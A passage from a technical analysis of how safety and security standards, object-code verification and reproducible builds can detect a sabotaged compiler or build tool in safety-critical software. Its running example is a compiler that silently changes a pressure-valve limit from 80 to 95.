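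Both reports are drafts, and the team may well complete them. ISO 26262 and years of practice probably helped by giving analysts a ready list of malfunctions to write down, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 gives them no comparable method for threats to tools.

If somebody fills in the missing row with "an attacker alters the compiler to change one limit", the answer on impact is clearly yes. An honest team would admit that its measures might not detect the change, so the compiler is rated LOW and goes to validation. The altered compiler passes because the attacker designed it to. Under the plan, the team must also specify additional security controls at this stage. Comparing the object code with the source would be a good one, but the team has to think of it themselves.

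The installation instructions in the QCC report include a useful control, a configuration file field for the checksum of the compiler archive that Bazel downloads. Bazel rejects an archive that does not match, so an intruder cannot succeed by swapping the file on the download server after the team has recorded the checksum.

The project's treatment of GCC is more doubtful. Eclipse S-CORE's *GCC Compiler Verification Report* rates both the safety impact and the security impact of GCC as "NO", because developers use it during development but not for production builds of safety-related software. The safety rating makes sense, since a mistranslation by GCC never reaches a car. But a tool whose errors are harmless can still give an attacker a way in. GCC runs on the developers' computers with their permissions, so an altered copy could edit source files or replace the production compiler on the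 same machine.

### Two vendors' proposals

TASKING and Validas, which both sell qualification products or services, have proposed ways to fill the gap in ISO/SAE 21434, but their proposals address quite different problems.

Vink describes how TASKING qualifies its own compilers for cybersecurity. The method adapts the validation criteria of ISO 26262, replacing functional requirements and errors with cybersecurity requirements and risks.

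TASKING combines two analyses to find the requirements. In the first, engineers who know the compiler's design list the ways it could introduce a security weakness into a customer's program. In the second, they search public catalogues of attack patterns for attacks that would apply, rank them by risk and choose countermeasures. The weaknesses fall into four groups: standard vulnerability classes, side channels (leaks through timing, for example), undefined behaviour, and "persistent state violations".

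A typical case is a program that overwrites a secret key in memory after using it. An optimising compiler may remove the overwrite because the program never reads that memory again. The C standard permits this, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker could find it. TASKING's remedies include compiler features that detect memory corruption, coding guidelines for the customer, and diagnostic messages about what the optimiser has done. Vink argues that optimisation need not introduce risks if the compiler gives its users enough of this information.

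This work is valuable and examines what the compiler does to a program, but it analyses the compiler that TASKING designed. The altered compiler translates `limit_pressure` into an ordinary comparison with the wrong number. The comparison involves no memory corruption, leak or undefined behaviour. The engineers would not find the alteration in their design documents, and the altered compiler would not print a diagnostic about it.

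Vink acknowledges this limit, saying that the analyses are meant to protect the customer's software and that the integrity of the compiler itself falls to other standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management. Vink argues that systems outside the vehicle are outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434. That reading seems too narrow, since clause 5.4.5 is explicitly about tools and suggests authenticating them. It is still good advice for the vendor and the customer to both follow an information security standard. Doing so makes it harder for an intruder to reach the compiler, though it provides no evidence about a copy that an intruder has already reached.

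Validas, a German company that sells tool qualification kits, divides the safety approach to tools into three stages: analysing the risk, reducing it through qualification, and using the tool safely. It argues that security has only the third stage, in the form of tool management, and calls the absence of the other two the "Tool Security Gap". On another page, it cites Thompson's compiler, Stuxnet, SolarWinds and XZ Utils as examples of attacks the gap can allow.

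It proposes giving each tool two ratings, a tool risk level for safety and a tool security level. A classification report and a security manual would accompany the ratings, and critical tools would be qualified for security as they now are for safety.

Validas is right that ISO/SAE 21434 lacks levels and qualification objectives. It is less fair in calling tool management reactive, because authenticating a tool before using it prevents some attacks. A separate security rating would also correct one weakness of the automotive method. A team that rates its compiler TCL1 because its tests would catch ordinary bugs could still give it a high security level, because a successful attacker could use it to do so much damage.

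However, Validas gives no criteria for setting the level and does not explain what qualification for security would involve. If it involved only more validation, the altered compiler would pass at any level. To catch it, the higher levels would have to require a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of the object code with the source.

### IEC 62443-4-1 and the vendor's development environment

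Industrial automation has a more detailed set of rules. IEC 62443-4-1 is the part of the IEC 62443 series that tells vendors how to develop products securely, and several of its requirements bear on tools:

- **Development environment.** The vendor needs technical and procedural controls that protect the product during development, production and delivery.
- **Code signing.** The vendor has to protect the private keys it uses to sign software against unauthorised access or modification.
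- **File integrity.** Customers must have a way to verify that the product's executables, scripts and other important files are unaltered.
- **Third-party components.** The vendor has to identify and manage the security risks of components from outside that become part of the product. If a supplier develops a component specially for the vendor and it could affect security, the supplier's own process has to meet the standard.

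A compiler is part of the development environment, so the first requirement applies to it. The requirement on third-party components applies to whatever ends up in the product, so it covers the compiler's run-time library but not the compiler itself.

The company that makes the controller running `limit_pressure` can make it harder for an intruder to replace the compiler by restricting access to its build server and logging every change. If an intruder succeeds anyway, or the compiler was already altered when the company bought it, the compiler turns correct source into a program with the wrong limit, 95 bar. The remaining controls do not detect this. The company signs the program with a well-protected key and sends it to the plant, where the integrity check succeeds, because the signature proves only that the program came from the company and was not changed afterwards, not that it matches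 its source.

Certification would probably not reveal the problem either. Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues (2023) describe the ISASecure certification scheme in *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps*. Before certifying a product, the scheme requires an assessment of the vendor's development process under IEC 62443-4-1 and tests of the product, including a scan for entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Embedded devices also undergo robustness tests, which look for programming errors and for ways to overload the device. The robustness tests don't cover malicious code, because the scheme deals with it in the assessment of the development process. A controller with the wrong pressure limit can pass both the scan and the robustness tests, since it can still handle malformed network traffic correctly and the database doesn't list a fault that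 only its author knows about. The certificate's value against this attack therefore depends on how well the build environment is protected.

The standard is more helpful when the product is itself an engineering tool. If a vendor develops software like STEP 7 under IEC 62443-4-1, the file integrity requirement gives customers a way to detect a replaced library like the one in Stuxnet.

### Aviation security documents

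In aviation, DO-326A sets out a security process for certifying aircraft, and DO-356A describes methods for carrying it out. Both cover intentional unauthorised electronic interaction with aircraft systems, a category that includes malware.

An applicant could reasonably treat a compromised compiler as a route for such an interaction, because it puts an attacker's code into the aircraft. In the security assessment, the applicant would then consider who could alter the compiler, how severely this would affect the aircraft, and which measures protect against it. For the relief valve in the hydraulic system, these measures might include control over the build computers and the object code analysis that DO-178C requires at Level A.

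The security analysis centres on the aircraft, its systems and their outside connections. A compiler is neither installed on the aircraft nor connected to it, so an analyst can reach it only by tracing the software back through the supplier's development process. Even then, finding that the build computers are well protected does not change how DO-330 treats the compiler. Security assessment and tool qualification are connected only if someone cites the threat as a reason for more verification of the object code.

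### The Cyber Resilience Act

Standards bind a tool vendor mainly through its customers' contracts, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, puts legal duties on the vendor directly. It covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market and that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It does not exempt development tools. A compiler that downloads updates or contacts a licence server clearly has such a connection. One that runs offline may still count, because the regulation includes connections through a larger system that contains the product.

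The regulation does not cover vehicles and aviation products that have their own EU rules. A compiler for car software is a separate product, so the car's exemption does not automatically extend to it. The regulation also does not cover tools that a company writes for its own use and never supplies to anyone, or free software developed and shared without commercial activity.

A vendor must assess the cybersecurity risks of its product, design the product accordingly and supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must protect the integrity of programs, commands and configuration against unauthorised changes. The vendor must also take care when including third-party components, list at least the main ones, test the product's security regularly and distribute updates securely. The regulation does not classify compilers as important or critical products, so their vendors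 can normally assess conformity themselves.

Under the regulation as adopted, vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and they must meet the other requirements from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. The other requirements apply to those older products only if the vendor substantially modifies them after the 2027 date, so a plant that keeps using a compiler it bought in 2025 may never have one that meets them.

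The regulation's reporting requirement is the part most likely to help the plant's engineers. The regulation counts an incident as severe if, among other things, it could lead to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. A vendor that discovers an altered compiler on its download server must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and it must also inform the affected users. The engineers could then examine the object code of `limit_pressure`, which they would otherwise have no particular reason to do.

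All of this depends on the vendor discovering the alteration. None of the duties specifically requires a vendor to show that its compiler translates programs correctly, or that the executable it sells corresponds to the source it reviewed. A diligent vendor might do both as part of its risk assessment and security tests, but a vendor that only scans for known vulnerabilities and signs its updates could honestly declare conformity for a compiler that an insider has altered.

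### Defences in chip design

Chip designers also depend on long chains of tools. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines attacks that reach a chip design purely through the software that engineers use to create it, and rates a wide range of defences against them.

The researchers began by examining open-source design tools. All ten in their main comparison ran with an ordinary user's permissions, and none opened a network connection. But a compromised tool needs neither special permissions nor a network connection to damage the design files its user gives it. The tools also contain a lot of third-party code. In Yosys, which translates a description of a circuit into logic gates, more than 90% of the functions in the executable come from third-party libraries.

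Hashmat and colleagues then used rules to combine attack types from earlier research into 717 possible paths. Each path links a way of compromising software, the capability this gives the attacker, a type of attack on the chip, a design stage and an outcome. The researchers rated the feasibility of 60 paths as high, 346 as medium and 311 as low, based on how well their observations of the tools supported each step. These ratings are not success rates, since the researchers carried out only three of the attacks.

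All three attacks used altered library functions against Yosys. The first copied the circuit design to another file as Yosys read it, and the second gave Yosys a fake or empty file in place of the design. The third inserted a line with an invalid component, which made later design stages fail. An engineer would soon notice the second and third attacks. The study therefore shows that a library can tamper with a design from inside a trusted tool, but it does not show that the tampering would get past the usual checks. The closest parallel to `limit_pressure` is a scenario the researchers call speculative, in which a library alters timing values so that the tool accepts a circuit that is too slow.

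For the defences, Hashmat and colleagues used the Center for Internet Security's guide to software supply chains as a framework and judged published techniques against the attack paths. They did not run the defences against the attacks, so these are expert assessments:

| Defence | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code changes and required approvals | Blocks unauthorised changes to source | Problems that arise after the change is accepted |
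| Isolated build machines | Limits tampering during the build | Malicious logic in the files that come out |
| Scans for known vulnerabilities | Finds outdated or vulnerable packages | Packages that work but contain a backdoor |
| Detection of unusual packages | Flags some backdoored tools | The purpose of code that looks normal |
| Signatures and records of origin | Shows where a file came from and resists tampering | A verified file that is compromised inside |

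Records of origin include provenance schemes such as SLSA, which document how a file was built and from which source. The researchers judge that reproducible builds also work well against tampering with tools.

The compiler that writes 95 fits the third column in almost every row. It works, has no known vulnerability, and can carry a valid signature. Detection of unusual packages is the most likely of the listed defences to find something odd in the file itself, though it can easily miss a few extra instructions. Hashmat and colleagues say that package checks generally lack "semantic inspection of functional intent", meaning that they do not determine what the code is for.

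### Protecting the tool and examining its output

Access control, signing, supplier vetting and incident reporting all reduce the chance that a team ends up with a compromised tool, or shorten the time it spends using one. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a sabotaged compiler, and these measures reduce it to 1 in 10,000, whatever the sabotage does. If the remaining sabotaged compilers are designed to pass validation, the team still has almost no chance of catching them. If it also compared the object code with the source, and this caught nine out of 10 alterations, the chance of undetected sabotage would fall to 1 in 100,000.

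The security rules contain little of this second kind of protection. S-CORE's template includes a comparison of a tool's output with its input, but only for documentation. TASKING studies what its compiler does to programs, but assumes that the compiler is the one it designed. IEC 62443-4-1 and the Cyber Resilience Act both call for security tests of the finished product. A test at the right pressure could expose the wrong limit, but neither document directs testers to look for differences between a program and its source.

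Chip designers, however, already make such comparisons for ordinary engineering reasons. In the standard design process that Hashmat and colleagues describe, a tool checks that the network of gates is equivalent to the description it came from. If `limit_pressure` were a circuit and the synthesis tool had changed 80 to 95, a formal equivalence checker would find that the two versions give different results at 90 bar, even if nobody had chosen 90 as a test value. An attacker would have to compromise the checker as well.

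## Nuclear protection software: checking machine code against source

Software engineers can make the same kind of comparison as chip designers. They check the object code of one program against its source, and repeat the check for every new build, instead of collecting evidence that the compiler usually translates correctly. They then don't have to trust the compiler for the code that the check covers. Engineers at Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station, did this in the early 1990s.

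### The Sizewell B comparison

Sizewell B's primary protection system is a set of computers that shuts the reactor down when measurements become unsafe. A secondary system does the same job with analogue circuits and no software. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to run until Nuclear Electric, the station's operator, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

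Part of the work behind that case was comparing the source code with the contents of the memory chips that control the system. The abstract of *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) calls the translation tools "one potential source of errors" and does not mention sabotage. Judging by this stated reason, Nuclear Electric was looking for accidental errors, but its method does not depend on why the object code is wrong.

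Ulbrich (2024), in *Fallstudie*, a lecture at the Technical University of Dortmund, describes the procedure. Engineers can't recover the original source from object code, so the team translated both into a third language. This was the intermediate language of MALPAS, a set of program analysis tools from a British defence research establishment. The steps were roughly these:

1. Split the object code back into the units that the compiler had produced, and disassemble it into readable instructions.
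2. Identify the variables and function parameters, using a table of names drawn from the source, and translate the instructions into the MALPAS language.
3. Translate the source, written in a simple language called PL/M-86, into the MALPAS language too.
4. Match each source statement with its machine instructions, using function calls, loops and branches as landmarks.
5. Turn each source statement into a condition on the result, and have MALPAS check that the matching instructions always satisfy it.

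Suppose `limit_pressure` had been part of this software. The source gives the condition that the valve opens exactly when the pressure is above 80 bar. The altered compiler's instructions open it above 95 bar, so MALPAS would report that they don't satisfy the condition. It would also reject the version that opens the valve above 95 bar or at exactly 81, because it uses algebra rather than chosen test values.

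The comparison found 11 discrepancies, one of which was a serious compiler defect. Ulbrich takes these results from a 2001 doctoral thesis by D. L. Buttle and says they leaked out without being officially published. The protection software had about 100,000 lines, but Ulbrich does not say how many of them the team compared.

The method had weaknesses that an attacker could have used. The disassembler did not support floating-point instructions, so the team had to handle these separately. MALPAS also treated 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit whole numbers as the same type unless an engineer added the distinction by hand. For example, a pressure sensor might report up to 1,000 bar as a 16-bit number, while a compiler makes `limit_pressure` read only the lowest 8 bits. The valve would open correctly from 81 to 255 bar, but a reading of 300 would become 44 and the valve would stay shut. Without the manual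 correction, the analysis would have shown no difference between the source and the machine code.

### Diverse back translation

Diverse back translation is an older method in which people or tools that had no part in producing a program start from the finished code, work out what it does, and compare the result with the original specification. According to Berard and Kreckel's *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), Krebs and Haspel proposed the method in 1984. They reconstructed specifications by hand and recognised that this was tedious even for tiny programs.

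The method is useful against sabotage because the analyst works without seeing the source. If the object code for `limit_pressure` contains 95, an analyst who has never seen the source will write down 95, while one who already expects 80 might miss the discrepancy.

In 1995, Halang, Krämer and Trybus pointed out that back translation becomes much faster if the specification is a function block diagram. Control engineers draw these diagrams by connecting ready-made blocks, such as adders and comparators. The analyst only has to work out which blocks the program uses and how they are connected, and doesn't need to be an expert in reactors to do so.

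Software can do part of this work. The tool RETRANS compares C code generated for Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform with the original diagrams. GET-R1, a tool for a Russian nuclear platform, starts from bytecode, a compact instruction format produced later in the tool chain. The starting point matters because a back translation that begins with C code cannot reveal anything a compiler does to that code afterwards.

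### What the TELEPERM XS tool chain proves

Berard and Kreckel, both of Framatome, describe the current tools for TELEPERM XS, which nuclear plants use for reactor protection. A control engineer draws a diagram from more than 100 types of block. A code generator turns the diagram into C, an independent verifier compares the C with the diagram, and the CompCert compiler translates the C into object code. The steps after drawing are automatic, and the tools don't let users intervene.

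The verifier checks that every block in the diagram appears in the C code with the right type and parameters, and that the code contains no extra blocks. It checks inputs, outputs and connections the same way. It also checks the order of execution, because an adder has to run before a multiplier that uses its result. It accepts any order for blocks that don't depend on each other. Berard and Kreckel think the verifier may be the nuclear industry's first complete and fully automatic tool for diverse back translation.

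If `limit_pressure` were a comparator block with the parameter 80, this check would detect an altered code generator that wrote 95 into the C code. The verifier shares no source code with the generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error. This separation would also work against an attacker who had altered only the generator.

CompCert, the compiler whose developers have proved most of its translation steps correct, handles the next stage. The proof checker Rocq rechecks the proof whenever someone builds CompCert from source, so an insider who made a proved step change 80 to 95 would break the proof. But if an intruder replaced the finished CompCert executable, Rocq would not detect it, because the proof covers the compiler's design, not the installed file.

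Some of CompCert is also unproved. One unproved part takes each command that copies a block of memory and expands it into individual machine instructions, and TELEPERM XS programs contain long runs of these commands. Berard and Kreckel have written a proved version of the expansion, which leaves a much simpler one-to-one translation to trust without proof. The new version and a change to the code generator together made the functions that route input signals 1.9 times faster on average across 82 processors. Framatome still has some practical and administrative work to do before it can use these improvements in its products.

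The proof also doesn't cover the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's output into the final executable. In another nuclear project, engineers used a tool called Valex to compare the linked executable with CompCert's record of the assembly code. This comparison would expose a linker that changed the limit, but not an altered CompCert, because its record would already contain 95.

Berard and Kreckel write that proving the translation "does not and will not obsolete comprehensive I&C system validation" (I&C is instrumentation and control). They point to a broad consensus, citing a 2010 position of seven European regulators and support organisations, that evidence about the tools supplements validation of the final result. Validation is still needed because, in the example, if a control engineer mistakenly types 95 into the diagram, even perfect tools will translate it into a program with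 the wrong limit. The certified tools do give a reason to believe that the results of simulations and model checking on the diagram also hold for the executable.

### Translation validation and the seL4 kernel

Translation validation proves that one particular piece of object code behaves as its source requires. This is narrower than CompCert's proof, which covers every program in advance, but it works with an ordinary compiler. The best-known example is the validation of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart).

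The developers of seL4 had already proved that its C code meets its specification. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the object code produced by unmodified GCC, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They had tried CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory, because CompCert's proof and the seL4 proof might interpret C differently.

*A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) describes how software can check object code against its C source. The software converts both into graphs, in which each node represents a calculation, a decision or a function call. It then pairs every C function with its compiled counterpart and tries to prove that, given equivalent inputs, the two return equivalent results and leave memory in the same state.

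The proof relies on an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. The check asks the solver for an input on which the two functions disagree. For the altered `limit_pressure`, with p for the pressure, the question is whether any p satisfies

(p > 80) ≠ (p > 95 or p = 81)

The solver would return a solution, such as p = 90. Every whole number from 82 to 95 is a solution. If the compiler had translated the function correctly, both sides would be the same and the solver would report that no solution exists, which amounts to a proof that the translation is correct for every possible pressure.

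When one function calls another, the software assumes that the called function's source and object code match while it checks the caller, and proves that match separately. A short loop with a fixed number of rounds can be written out in full. For other loops, the software uses induction, showing that if the source and object code agree at the start of one round, they also agree at the start of the next.

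Checking the machine code against the source does not require knowing what triggers the altered compiler. Once the compiler has written 95 into the object code, the check can compare that value with the source. The check can also detect a trigger that operates later, in the plant. If the compiler adds code that keeps the valve shut after a certain date, and the date is stored in memory, the solver can choose a date that exposes the difference.

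Sewell and colleagues ran the check at two of GCC's optimisation levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved equivalent | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Proof abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proofs covered all the C functions that the earlier verification had covered. Most of the 26 gaps were functions that control the hardware directly, which the earlier work had also left out. Most of the failures at level 2 arose because GCC had rearranged a loop so thoroughly that the software could no longer match it with the source. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs at either level.

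Proofs for 145 of the 225 functions are much better than none when the concern is accidental bugs. But an attacker who knows which functions lack a proof can put the sabotage in one of those 80, so the engineers would have to examine them in some other way.

Keeping the check up to date has proved difficult. The project blog post *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021) announced a proof down to the executable for a 64-bit processor design. But seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one configuration, on a 32-bit ARM board, and not for the RISC-V, 64-bit ARM or Intel versions. Spinale reported in September 2025 that the software had to catch up with changes in seL4 and GCC. A rewrite was under way, and the part that checks a proof was complete, but the part that searches for one was not.

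### What engineers still have to trust

Comparing object code with source replaces trust in the compiler with trust in a smaller set of things, each of which can fail or be attacked.

If the disassembler shows 80, the value in the source, where the object code contains 95, the comparison wrongly succeeds. Such an error is realistic even without an attacker. Yang and Nagy report in *BIN2WRONG* that tools for turning executables back into C often get the meaning wrong. The seL4 project reduces the risk by having its decompiler prove, for each function, that the extracted description matches the machine instructions.

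An altered solver in the comparison tool could report that no input makes the source and machine code behave differently. Even an unaltered solver may contain bugs, and *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* relied on solvers built for speed. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to repeat the result with more dependable tools. Spinale's separation of proof search from proof checking also helps, because errors in the search don't matter if the check is sound, so only the checker needs strong protection.

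All these methods assume that the processor carries out each instruction as its documentation describes. Researchers tested the ARM model behind the seL4 proof extensively against real processors. Those tests are good evidence that the model describes the instruction set correctly, but much weaker evidence that nobody has altered a processor to misbehave on one rare sequence of instructions.

The seL4 proof applies to the executable file and doesn't cover loading it into memory. Stuxnet changed the code at this stage, between the engineer's PC and the controller. Nuclear Electric's comparison came closer to the running system because it checked the contents of the memory chips. With a modern controller, engineers could compare the checked file with code read back through independent equipment.

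The source needs similar care, because an altered configuration control tool could show reviewers a correct copy of `limit_pressure` and supply a false one to both the compiler and the comparison tool. The checkers should get their source from the reviewers rather than the build server.

### Cost and scale

Ulbrich reports that the independent verification of the Sizewell B software took an estimated 250 person-years, and that Westinghouse, one of the station's builders, had already invested about as much. The estimate includes design reviews, source analysis and about 55,000 random tests, so comparing the machine code with the source accounts for only part of it. The full estimate works out at one person-year for every 400 lines. At that rate, a product with 10 million lines would need 25,000 person-years.

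Despite this effort, The Independent reported, outside specialists wrote to Nuclear Electric that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. They also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and comparing source and object code cannot fill those gaps.

Automation has cut the labour, but it works best on simple programs. Ulbrich notes that PL/M is a very simple language and that some optimisations, such as unrolling loops, could have made the Sizewell B comparison impossible. The seL4 researchers had to make small changes to the kernel's source and adjust their software when they switched versions of GCC. Choosing optimisation level 1 over level 2 made the kernel's operations 15% to 20% slower. A car company with millions of lines of code from many suppliers, compiled for speed, would find this kind of checking much harder.

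TELEPERM XS avoids most of these difficulties because its generated C code runs straight from beginning to end. Peleska and Haxthausen's *OBJECT CODE VERIFICATION FOR SAFETY-CRITICAL RAILWAY CONTROL SYSTEMS* describes a similar approach for railways. Restricting how engineers develop the control software makes a fully automatic check of the object code efficient enough to replace expensive compiler validation, so they can use any off-the-shelf compiler.

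Few teams have to go this far. Even at Level A, DO-178C requires only traceability. The nuclear standard IEC 60880 requires protection against errors that translation tools might introduce. British nuclear projects still use MALPAS. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that Atkins chose it to check the plant's protection software. Checking the output is not enough on its own, because guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that a safety assessment cannot be limited to verifying and testing the finished code.

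The results so far also give most companies little incentive to compare machine code with source. The comparison at Sizewell B found one serious compiler defect and the one for seL4 found none, so a team that worries only about accidents may reasonably prefer to spend its money on more testing. A team that worries about sabotage has more reason to make the comparison, because an attacker can prepare for known tests but can't make machine code with a changed value equivalent to its source.

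Such a team could start with its most dangerous functions. The object code of `limit_pressure` might be only a few dozen instructions long, and an engineer with an independent disassembler could compare it with the source in an afternoon. This would catch the altered limit. But a compiler could instead leave `limit_pressure` alone and alter another function to close the valve again a moment later, so the engineer would also have to check all other code that can write to the valve's output.

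## Rebuilding software and comparing the results

Comparing two builds is much easier than comparing object code with source, which requires specialists and works best on simple programs. It takes only a second computer and a program that compares files, but it can reveal a compromised compiler only if the builds used different copies of the compiler and only one copy was altered.

A build process is reproducible if it gives bit-for-bit identical output from the same source, tools and settings. People can then check a program without trusting the computer that built it. Suppose the manufacturer of the controller that runs `limit_pressure` and an outside assessor each build the software on their own machines and compare checksums of the results. A 256-bit checksum can be written as 64 characters, which is short enough to compare over the phone. If the manufacturer's compiler has written 95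 and the assessor's 80, the checksums will differ.

### Removing accidental differences

Two honest builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons. These are the usual ones:

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the time of the build into the file | Give every build the same fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
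| File paths | Debugging information includes the folder where the source was stored, which often contains a user's name | Build in a folder with a standard name, or have the compiler substitute one |
| Ordering | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the linker joins them in the order it receives them | Sort the list first |
| Randomness | A tool generates random names, or several tasks finish in a different order each time | Fix the starting value of the random numbers and collect the results in a set order |
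| Local settings | The machine's name or language setting affects the output | Set them to standard values |
| Versions | One machine has a slightly newer library | Record the exact version of everything and install only that |

This work matters because sabotage can change very little of a program. The altered limit may differ by a single byte, since 80 is 50 in hexadecimal and 95 is 5F. If dates and paths already account for 5,000 differing bytes, an engineer could easily overlook one more. Once the accidental differences are gone, any remaining difference needs an explanation.

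Standardising the builds can also hide a trigger. Suppose the altered compiler misbehaves only on a machine with a particular name. If both builders give their machines the same standard name, the compiler will misbehave in both builds or in neither. Testers can avoid this by varying things that should not affect the output, such as the machine's name and the real date, and investigating any change in the output.

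### What a match shows

A match between two builds shows that nothing specific to one builder's machine affected the output. Either nobody tampered with the builds, or both were altered in the same way.

A match does not show that the compiler translated the source correctly, because a rebuild recreates the conditions that cause a systematic fault. Rebuilding a program with the same version of GCC would never have revealed the halving bug that Leroy describes. However, a rebuild can reveal random hardware failures. If a memory fault on the build server flips the top bit of the limit, 80 becomes 208, and a second build is very unlikely to repeat the error.

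An intruder might have altered only the manufacturer's copy of the compiler that writes 95, as Stuxnet altered STEP 7 at the user's site, or the vendor's official release might already have been compromised. A rebuild would reveal different things in these two cases. The table shows what different comparisons would find, assuming that the trigger depends only on the source code.

| Comparison | One altered copy | Compromised official release |
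|---|---|---|
| Two builds on the manufacturer's server | Match, both with 95 | Match, both with 95 |
| The manufacturer's build and one on a separate machine with its own copy of the compiler | Differ, 95 against 80 | Match, both with 95 |
| Object code and source | Differ, 95 against 80 | Differ, 95 against 80 |

The separate machine needs a compiler from a separate source. If the assessor copies the compiler from the manufacturer's server, or downloads it from the same hacked website, both builds will contain 95. An installation disc the assessor has kept since before the attack would be safer.

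A mismatch does not show which build is wrong. A third build may help, but two of the three could come from the same bad download, so a majority vote isn't reliable. Engineers should examine the object code where the files differ, which is much less work than examining the whole program.

Checking the compiler's files against the vendor's checksums would also expose the altered copy, without a second build. But rebuilding covers more of the process, because the output also depends on the linker, the libraries, the build scripts and the operating system. Malware could swap a source file as the compiler reads it, without changing any of the tools. The tools' checksums would then be correct, but the finished program would differ from the one the assessor built.

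Customers can also rebuild the compiler itself and compare it with the official release, if the vendor publishes the compiler's source and the build is reproducible. This would expose tampering with the release on the vendor's build server. It would not expose sabotage in the published source, which reviewers would have to find, or a self-reproducing backdoor like Thompson's. Diverse double-compiling is designed to detect a backdoor of Thompson's kind. Engineers compile the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the second result with the official executable.

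### Tools in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Unlike the safety standards, it is explicitly concerned with attackers. However, meeting its older requirement for development tools, ALC_TAT, would not reveal a compromised tool.

ALC_TAT requires developers to use well-defined tools that give consistent and predictable results. To check this, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has evaluators read the tool's documentation to see whether it unambiguously defines every statement and option the developer used. The critical test is whether an evaluator can understand the product's source code. This guards against ambiguity, which can cause accidental security holes. But the compiler that writes 95 comes with the same manual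 as a non-malicious one, so it passes.

The 2022 edition added a family of requirements called ALC_TDA, for "TOE development artifacts". TOE stands for "target of evaluation", the product under examination. The evaluation laboratory atsec (2024) describes the purpose of these artifacts as helping to determine whether the development process is trusted. Common Criteria (2022) sets out which requirements belong to each of the seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7:

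| Requirement | What it adds | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_TAT.1 | Well-defined development tools | EAL4 |
| ALC_TAT.2 | Coding standards for the developer's own code | EAL5 |
| ALC_TAT.3 | Coding standards for all code, including suppliers' | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| ALC_TDA.1 | A protected record of exactly which source files went into the product | None |
| ALC_TDA.2 | A match between that record and the files under configuration control | None |
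| ALC_TDA.3 | Regeneration of the product and an explanation of any differences | None |

ALC_TDA.2 could help against an altered configuration control tool that gives reviewers and the compiler different files. Under ALC_TDA, two files with the same name but different contents must have different identifiers, and a developer could use checksums for these. The checksum recorded during the build would then differ from the checksum of the file the reviewers approved, unless the attacker had also altered the program that records checksums.

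ALC_TDA.3 is close to a reproducible build. Under the wording in Common Criteria (2025), which includes a minor correction, the developer regenerates the product by applying the development tools to another copy of the source. The developer must then explain any functional differences between the regenerated copy and the original, taking any visible differences into account. If the two files show no visible differences, the developer has nothing to explain. Otherwise, the evaluator checks that the explanation covers the visible differences, for instance by looking at both files in a program that displays their bytes.

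This requirement is weaker than an independent rebuild. The developer regenerates the software, and must use another copy of the source but not another copy of the tools. A manufacturer could therefore regenerate the controller's software on the same server with the same altered compiler, get a pressure limit of 95 both times, and pass. The files also don't have to be identical, so a developer could explain thousands of differing bytes as dates and paths, and an evaluator might not notice that one of them was the pressure limit.

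No assurance level includes ALC_TDA, so a product can reach even EAL7 without anyone rebuilding it. Developers can add ALC_TDA voluntarily, and according to Common Criteria they often do, but that statement can hardly be based on experience with ALC_TDA, which was new in the same edition. Developers cannot add it if their product claims exact conformance to a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, unless the profile includes ALC_TDA.

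The newest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (May 2026), appears to leave this part of the scheme unchanged. It still contains all six requirements, and the only main changes it lists are a review of the terminology and an addition to an unrelated requirement.

### Deterministic builds in safety assessments

Some safety projects already use reproducible builds as evidence. Albertella, of the British software company Codethink, describes one example, the company's Deterministic Construction Service, an automated process for building software and controlling changes to it. The certification company exida qualified a reference version under the tool rules of ISO 26262, for use with software up to ASIL D. ELISA (2022), a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, republished Albertella's article.

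The service builds the software twice and compares the results. If they are identical, the team may consider its inputs and build steps to be under control. The inputs include the source, libraries, tools, instructions and computing environment. If the results differ, the team investigates whether something unrecorded is influencing the build. To obtain the qualification, Codethink analysed how the service could fail and derived requirements and tests from the analysis. It also deliberately introduced faults to show that its countermeasures worked.

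Albertella presents all this as a way to control inputs and manage change, and does not mention attackers. One listed benefit is showing that the build is isolated from "environmental disturbances". The article therefore addresses errors rather than security, but several of the comparisons it recommends would also help against sabotage.

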